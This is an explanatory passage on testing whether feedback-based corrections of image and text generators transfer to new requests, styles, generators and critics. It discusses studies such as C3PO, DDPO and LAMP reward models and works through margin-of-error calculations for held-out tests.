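Critics see only a small share of what a generator will make. If the corrected generator does well on the few hundred requests they worked on, it may have learned what "desolate" looks like, or only how to handle those requests. A held-out test can distinguish these possibilities by comparing the corrected generator's work with the original's, using requests, styles, generators or critics that played no part in the training.

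The table lists five kinds of transfer, roughly from easiest to hardest, with the desolate funfair as the example.

| What is new | Example | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | More pictures for the same request | Training changed only a few particular pictures |
| Requests | A desolate pier or bus station | The generator learned about funfairs, not desolation |
| Styles or genres | A nostalgic watercolour, a tense comic-book page | The correction covers only one style |
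| Generator | The same critiques train a different image generator | The critiques describe one generator's habits |
| Critics | Another photographer judges the pictures | The correction fits only one person's taste |

The order is only rough, because two generators that learned from similar pictures may share a fault, and a correction may transfer between them more easily than from photographs to watercolours. Testing another generator also takes a second round of training, in which the developer reuses the preference pairs or the reward model.

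### When a correction goes too far

A correction can also reach requests where nobody wants it. After training on desolate funfairs, a generator might make every funfair grey, including the one on a child's birthday invitation. A test of only requests for desolate scenes wouldn't catch this, because the generator would pass it.

The simple reward model from earlier, which multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight, shows how this happens. Suppose it has two weights for warm light, a general one for all requests and a special one only for requests that ask for desolation. The hand-edited picture has a warmth of 0.1 and the golden-hour original 0.9, so the first training step changes the general weight by −0.4. It changes the special weight by the same amount, because every critique so far concerns a desolate request, where both weights apply. The reward model now penalises warm light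 in cheerful pictures as well.

One comparison for a cheerful request repairs most of the damage. If the critic prefers a warm picture (0.9) to a grey one (0.1), the next step raises the general weight by about 0.46, to +0.06, and doesn't change the special weight. Warm light now counts slightly in favour of a cheerful picture and still counts against a desolate one (0.06 − 0.40 = −0.34). Real networks don't have two weights this neatly separated, but the same ambiguity arises when all the critiques concern one mood.

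The test should use paired requests that differ only in mood. In this example, which uses invented figures, one request is for a desolate funfair and the other for a cheerful one, and a critic counts how many of 100 pictures look bleak for each request.

| Generator | Bleak pictures, desolate request | Bleak pictures, cheerful request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Corrected, version A | 75 | 3 | 72 |
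| Corrected, version B | 75 | 60 | 15 |

Both corrected versions do equally well on the desolate request, but version B separates the two moods no better than the original did. It has replaced a sunny default with a gloomy one. Adding a plain request for "a funfair" would show the default directly. Testing 20 places in both moods is also better than making 100 pictures of one funfair.

Language models have the same problem with written feedback. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." With existing methods, the better a model followed the feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour changed on prompts where the feedback didn't apply.

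Their method, C3PO, divides requests into three groups. Suppose the feedback asks for code without explanation in answer to specific Python questions. A request to write a queue in Python is in scope. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular is near scope, because it looks related but should get an ordinary answer. A question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope. GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope requests, and the out-of-scope ones come from an existing dataset. The model then revises its own in-scope answers to follow the feedback, which produces preference pairs, and answers the other requests as usual. The training loss is

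loss = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ · L_imitate(out of scope) + λ₂ · L_imitate(near scope)

L_DPO is the DPO loss on the revised and original answers. L_imitate is the imitation loss on the model's own earlier answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves those answers. C3PO followed the feedback about as well as a model that had it in the prompt, and reduced the feedback's unwanted spread by 30%. However, the method was designed for text assistants, and GPT-4 wrote some of the feedback. It is also easier to tell where a rule about emojis or Python applies than where feedback about mood does.

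In the funfair example, the near-scope requests might include a cheerful funfair and a grey but peaceful beach. The critic should check the original generator's pictures for these requests before training preserves them, because the generator may have misread some requests here too.

A correction can also be too strong for the requests it was meant for. Stephan and colleagues derive what DPO would do in the ideal case with pairs of this kind. If π₋ is the original model's behaviour and π₊ is its behaviour when it revises with the feedback in view, the best model is proportional to

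π₊^(1/β) · π₋^(1 − 1/β)

Suppose the original generator answers the desolate request with a bleak picture 10% of the time without the critique and 60% of the time with it, and with a golden picture otherwise. Training would raise the 10% to 60% with β at 1, to 29% with β at 2, and to 95% with β at 0.5. Developers often set β well below 1, so training can take a correction further than the reviser did.

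### New requests in the same style

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes an early test of whether improvements carry over to new requests. It introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as an action and rewards the finished picture. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion on requests for 45 common animals, rewarding pictures according to a model's prediction of people's aesthetic ratings. The improvement carried over very well to 38 other animals and less well to 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and coffee cups.

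This transfer may not have been desirable. The generator had raised its score by turning naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings, so a toaster may have scored higher only because it had become a drawing too. All the scores came from the reward model, and they couldn't distinguish a useful correction from a general shift towards drawings. Paired requests for a photograph and a drawing of the same toaster would have shown which had happened.

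Another DDPO experiment used requests for animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. A vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how closely its description matched the request. Some requests, such as a dolphin riding a bike, had never succeeded before training. The researchers note that training on such a request alone would probably have achieved nothing, because no picture would have earned a reward. Results for these requests improved because the generator had learned from the others. This qualifies the earlier point that training can't raise a probability of zero. A generator that never makes a desolate funfair might still learn to make one from critiques of desolate piers, if it sometimes gets the piers right.

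The effect also reached new activities, such as taking an exam. But nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like, which nobody had asked for. The researchers suggest this happened because animals doing human activities mostly appear in cartoons, or because the vision-language model recognised cartoons more easily.

In the Apple study, the designers criticised screens for about 200 descriptions. The reward models then scored screens for about 11,600 descriptions, nearly all new to the designers, and human judges compared the retrained generators on 210 further descriptions. The gains from marks and edits therefore carried over to descriptions that no designer had seen.

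The new descriptions were fairly similar to the old ones, though, because a language model had written both sets in response to similar prompts. Wu and colleagues removed duplicates and found no exact matches with the training data, but they acknowledge that some descriptions may be close, such as a login screen for a bank and a sign-in page for a financial planner. Testing on similar descriptions is reasonable if users will mostly ask for ordinary screens. To measure how much an improvement depends on close matches, a developer can rank the test requests by their similarity to the nearest training request, then compare the win rates in the closer and more distant halves.

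Ye and Benton used 500 story topics for training and 150 for evaluation, all from the same distribution. They again used Opus in place of the expert reader. They also used 50 of the evaluation topics to choose the judge's rubrics, so the rubrics' results may be slightly inflated. For research plans, they chose rubrics using 60 proposals, which may have been the entire test set of about 60. The results for fine-tuned judges are less prone to this bias because those judges learned from work on the training topics.

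The remedy is to split the requests into three sets: one for training, one for choosing rubrics and deciding when to stop training, and one that nobody uses until the final test. If the result is disappointing and training resumes, the next test needs new requests.

Neither study is much of a test of aesthetic intent. A topic of one to five words or a description of an app screen leaves most of the mood unspecified, so a better story or a tidier screen isn't evidence that the generator would interpret "desolate" correctly in a new request.

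### New styles and genres

A misreading of mood is harder to correct in a new style because the picture may need the opposite of the change that worked before. A crooked horizon is usually a fault in both a photograph and a watercolour, but warm light spoils a desolate picture and helps a nostalgic one. The closest recent studies train models on finished work instead of critiques, and none shows that a correction of mood carries over to a new style.

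*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) made preference pairs from professional photographs. A program found the most eye-catching part of each photograph, and an older image model repainted that part, often making it worse. The photograph was the preferred picture and the repainted version was the rejected one, so the two differed mainly in one region, much like a picture before and after a critic's edit. Generators retrained on 512 such pairs did about as well on automatic measures as generators trained by conventional preference methods.

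That result doesn't tell us whether the improvement extends to paintings or cartoons. It might, because the repainting mostly introduced faults of execution, which look bad in almost any style. Training on these pairs is less likely to correct a mood. Chen and colleagues kept only photographs with above-average colourfulness, to exclude those that looked flat or low in contrast. This filter would probably have removed the washed-out funfair snapshot.

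*Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three language models on examples from 13 genres improved their performance on writing benchmarks outside the training data. Human ratings of responses to 50 requests supported this result. Output also became steadily more varied as the number of training genres increased. The models learned from examples, not corrections, but it is a reasonable guess from these results that 200 critiques spread over ten styles would transfer better than 200 critiques of one style.

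A direct test would leave out one style at a time. The developer corrects the generator with critiques of work in nine styles, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each style has been left out once. The drop in improvement from the nine styles to the tenth shows how much of the correction depends on having critiques of work in that style. The ten training runs take a lot of compute, but the critics need to write their critiques only once.

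### Other generators

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, people marked and scored pictures that mostly came from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. The researchers deliberately used the resulting reward model on Muse, a generator with a different design. Muse made eight pictures for each of 12,564 requests, and the reward model scored them for plausibility. The researchers kept the highest-scoring picture for each request if it scored above 0.8, then fine-tuned Muse on the pictures they kept.

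Six people then compared the original and the fine-tuned Muse on 100 new requests, without knowing which was which.

| The fine-tuned Muse's picture was | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| Much better | 21.5% |
| Slightly better | 30.3% |
| About the same | 31.3% |
| Slightly worse | 12.7% |
| Much worse | 4.2% |

The fine-tuned version was better in 52% of judgements and worse in 17%. The six judgements of each pair of pictures aren't independent, but even if all 600 contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, the 35-point lead has a margin of error of about 15 points. This is fairly strong evidence that feedback on one generator's work can improve a generator of a different type.

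However, the judges compared plausibility alone, so the test shows only that correcting poor execution can transfer. The same reward model was much less accurate at finding where images departed from the request, and *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* gives no comparable test of whether fine-tuned Muse followed requests better. The researchers also used the predicted aesthetic score to steer a third generator, Latent Diffusion, but illustrated this with one picture of a paperclip.

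Apple's second experiment tested design critiques. Wu and colleagues used the reward model that had learned from the 181 marked screens to train two more language models, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone or similar device, and the newer Qwen3-Coder. The six judges from the research team again compared screens blind.

Both models did better after training. The corrected Qwen3-Coder came first overall, and the judges preferred its screens to those of GPT-5, a much larger model. This is an impressive result for 181 screens, although the comparison with GPT-5 provides little evidence about transfer. Even without the correction, Qwen3-Coder did significantly better than the corrected version of the older model whose screens the designers had marked, so a better starting model mattered more than the designers' marks in that comparison.

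Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only models from the Qwen family, so the experiment may overstate how widely the correction applies. The outputs did look quite different from the original generator's, which is some evidence of real transfer.

The experiment also lacks a control. Plain UIClip, the starting point for the reward model, had already improved the original generator. But the researchers didn't train the two additional generators with it, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the designers' marks. A fair test of transfer would compare three versions of each new generator: one without reward-model training, one trained with plain UIClip, and one trained with the reward model after the critiques.

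### A reward model on other genres and critics

The most detailed evidence on other genres and critics concerns a reward model for prose. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained Writing Quality Reward Models on 1,000 samples from LAMP, the corpus of language-model paragraphs edited by professional writers. The best model learned both to pick the better of two paragraphs and to predict the scores from 1 to 10 that the writers gave.

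On new pairs from LAMP, it picked the better paragraph 72.6% of the time. The researchers then tested it on four outside datasets: Synthetic Mirror, Art or Artifice, Style Mimic and LM Arena. The table compares it with the AI detector Pangram and OpenAI's language model o3, neither of which was trained on the LAMP edits for this test.

| Dataset | What each pair compares | Whose choice counts | Pairs | Reward model | Pangram | o3 |
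|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | AI and human | Experts | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| Art or Artifice | Two AI texts, or AI and human | Experts | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | Experts | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| LM Arena | Two AI texts | The public | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |

The 99.8% on Synthetic Mirror doesn't show that the reward model learned more than how to recognise AI prose, because the AI detector got every pair right. The reward model could plausibly have learned only that, since in every training pair the rejected paragraph was pure AI writing and the preferred one contained human edits.

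Style Mimic is a better test of taste. It compares passages by award-winning authors with imitations by creative writing students, so recognising AI prose doesn't help. The reward model scored 67.3%, well above chance, which suggests that it learned something about good writing from edits of bad AI paragraphs. But o3 did equally well without those edits. The researchers also used LAMP to train seven reward models built on a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and these scored only between 36% and 54%. The transfer therefore depended heavily on the model and on how it was trained.

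On Art or Artifice, the reward model worked on stories of up to 3,000 words, although the paragraphs in LAMP have at most 400. This result is also fragile, because a version that learned only to compare paragraphs, without predicting scores, got 54.2%. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried ten versions and highlighted the one with the best average on this benchmark, which includes LAMP pairs, so its results are probably a little too favourable.

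On LM Arena, the reward model's accuracy of 51.0% could not be distinguished from chance, since the margin of error with 1,959 pairs is about 2 points. Different taste may be one reason, because the model learned from professional writers while members of the public cast the LM Arena votes. The votes may also be too noisy to predict well, since no model in the comparison reached 60%.

In a further test, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 first drafts, and versions of these models that had learned from the LAMP edits produced 20 revisions of each. The researchers removed revisions that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen remaining revision and the highest-scoring revision. On average, the draft ranked 2.26, the random revision 2.09 and the highest-scoring revision 1.58, where 1 is best. The writers agreed with the reward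 model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point.

Some of the drafts were product marketing, a genre that LAMP doesn't cover, and the highest-scoring revision ranked first there too. But the nine writers were recruited through the mailing lists of leading American writing programmes, so they had much the same background as the people who edited LAMP. The test therefore shows transfer only to new critics with similar training.

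These results show that a judge can transfer, but they don't test a retrained generator. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't train any generator against the reward model. They used it to choose among 20 revisions that an editing model had already written, which exploits its weaknesses far less than training does. Ye and Benton found that a judge's agreement with the expert before training doesn't show how long the judge will stay reliable. A reward model that scores well on new genres is therefore worth trying in training, but the generator's new work still needs its own held-out test.

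The researchers also retrained the reward model with 180 added paragraphs by human writers. They gave paragraphs by five award-winning authors a score of 10 and paragraphs by writing students 7.5. The retrained model gave passages by 50 award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while the medians for several language models were between 4.8 and 6.6. The researchers see this as evidence that the model generalised from five authors to 50. It may instead have learned to score any human prose highly, because all the added paragraphs were written by humans and had high scores.

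*CREward* (2025) reports similar results for pictures. Its reward model, which scores the creativity of an object's shape, material and texture, still performed well on pictures of five new objects but did less well on ordinary photographs. The test measured agreement with another AI model, Gemma, so it provides little evidence of how well the scores match people's judgments.

Transfer between critics is hardest where their tastes differ. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) presents a model, trained on 70,000 ratings, that predicts what a particular user will like. Its predictions can steer a generator towards that user's taste, but the researchers report that prediction is still difficult when users strongly disagree. A high average across critics can hide this difficulty, because it may come mostly from pictures that nearly everyone likes.

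A held-out test with new critics should report results separately for requests on which the critics disagree. Each new critic also needs the requester's written description of the intended mood.

### How many styles a test needs

Suppose a developer tests a corrected generator on 10 styles that no critic worked on, with 20 requests in each. For each request, a critic compares the corrected generator's picture with the original generator's, without knowing which is which, and chooses the one closer to the request. The corrected generator wins 60% of the 200 comparisons.

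If the comparisons are independent, the margin of error (at the usual 95% level) is

1.96 × √( 0.6 × 0.4 / 200 ) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 points. The true win rate then probably lies between 53% and 67%, and the correction appears to help in new styles.

But 20 requests in the same style aren't 20 separate pieces of evidence. If the correction happens to suit watercolours, the generator will tend to win on most of the watercolour requests. The within-style correlation ρ measures this effect. It is 0 if results in the same style are no more alike than results in different styles, and 1 if every comparison within a style has the same result. The correlation multiplies the margin by

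√( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )

where m is the number of requests per style. With 20 requests and a correlation of 0.1, this is √2.9, or about 1.7. The margin grows to about 12 points and the range to between 48% and 72%, so chance is no longer excluded.

A correlation of 0.1 means that the true win rates of different styles have a standard deviation of about 15 points. Many styles would then have win rates between 45% and 75%, which is plausible for a correction of light and mood.

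Adding styles helps more than adding requests. The table keeps the 60% win rate and the correlation of 0.1.

| Styles | Requests per style | Total comparisons | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 9.4 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 8.0 points |

With only 10 styles, the margin of error never falls below 9.6 points, however many requests the developer adds. Twenty styles with 10 requests each give a slightly smaller margin with only 200 comparisons. The number of critics also matters, because 200 judgements from one person mostly show what that person thinks.

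The developer can calculate the margin from the win rate for each style, without guessing the correlation. The margin is the standard deviation of the ten rates, divided by √10 and multiplied by 2.26, the appropriate factor for ten values. In this example the standard deviation would be about 19 points and the margin about 13, a little wider than before because ten styles give only a rough idea of how much styles vary.

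It also helps to check the win rate for each style, because an average of 60% could mean that the correction helps slightly in every style, or that it wins 75% of the time in seven styles and 25% in the other three. In the second case, the developer should collect critiques in those three styles before releasing the generator, including critiques of requests for which the original generator's choice was right.
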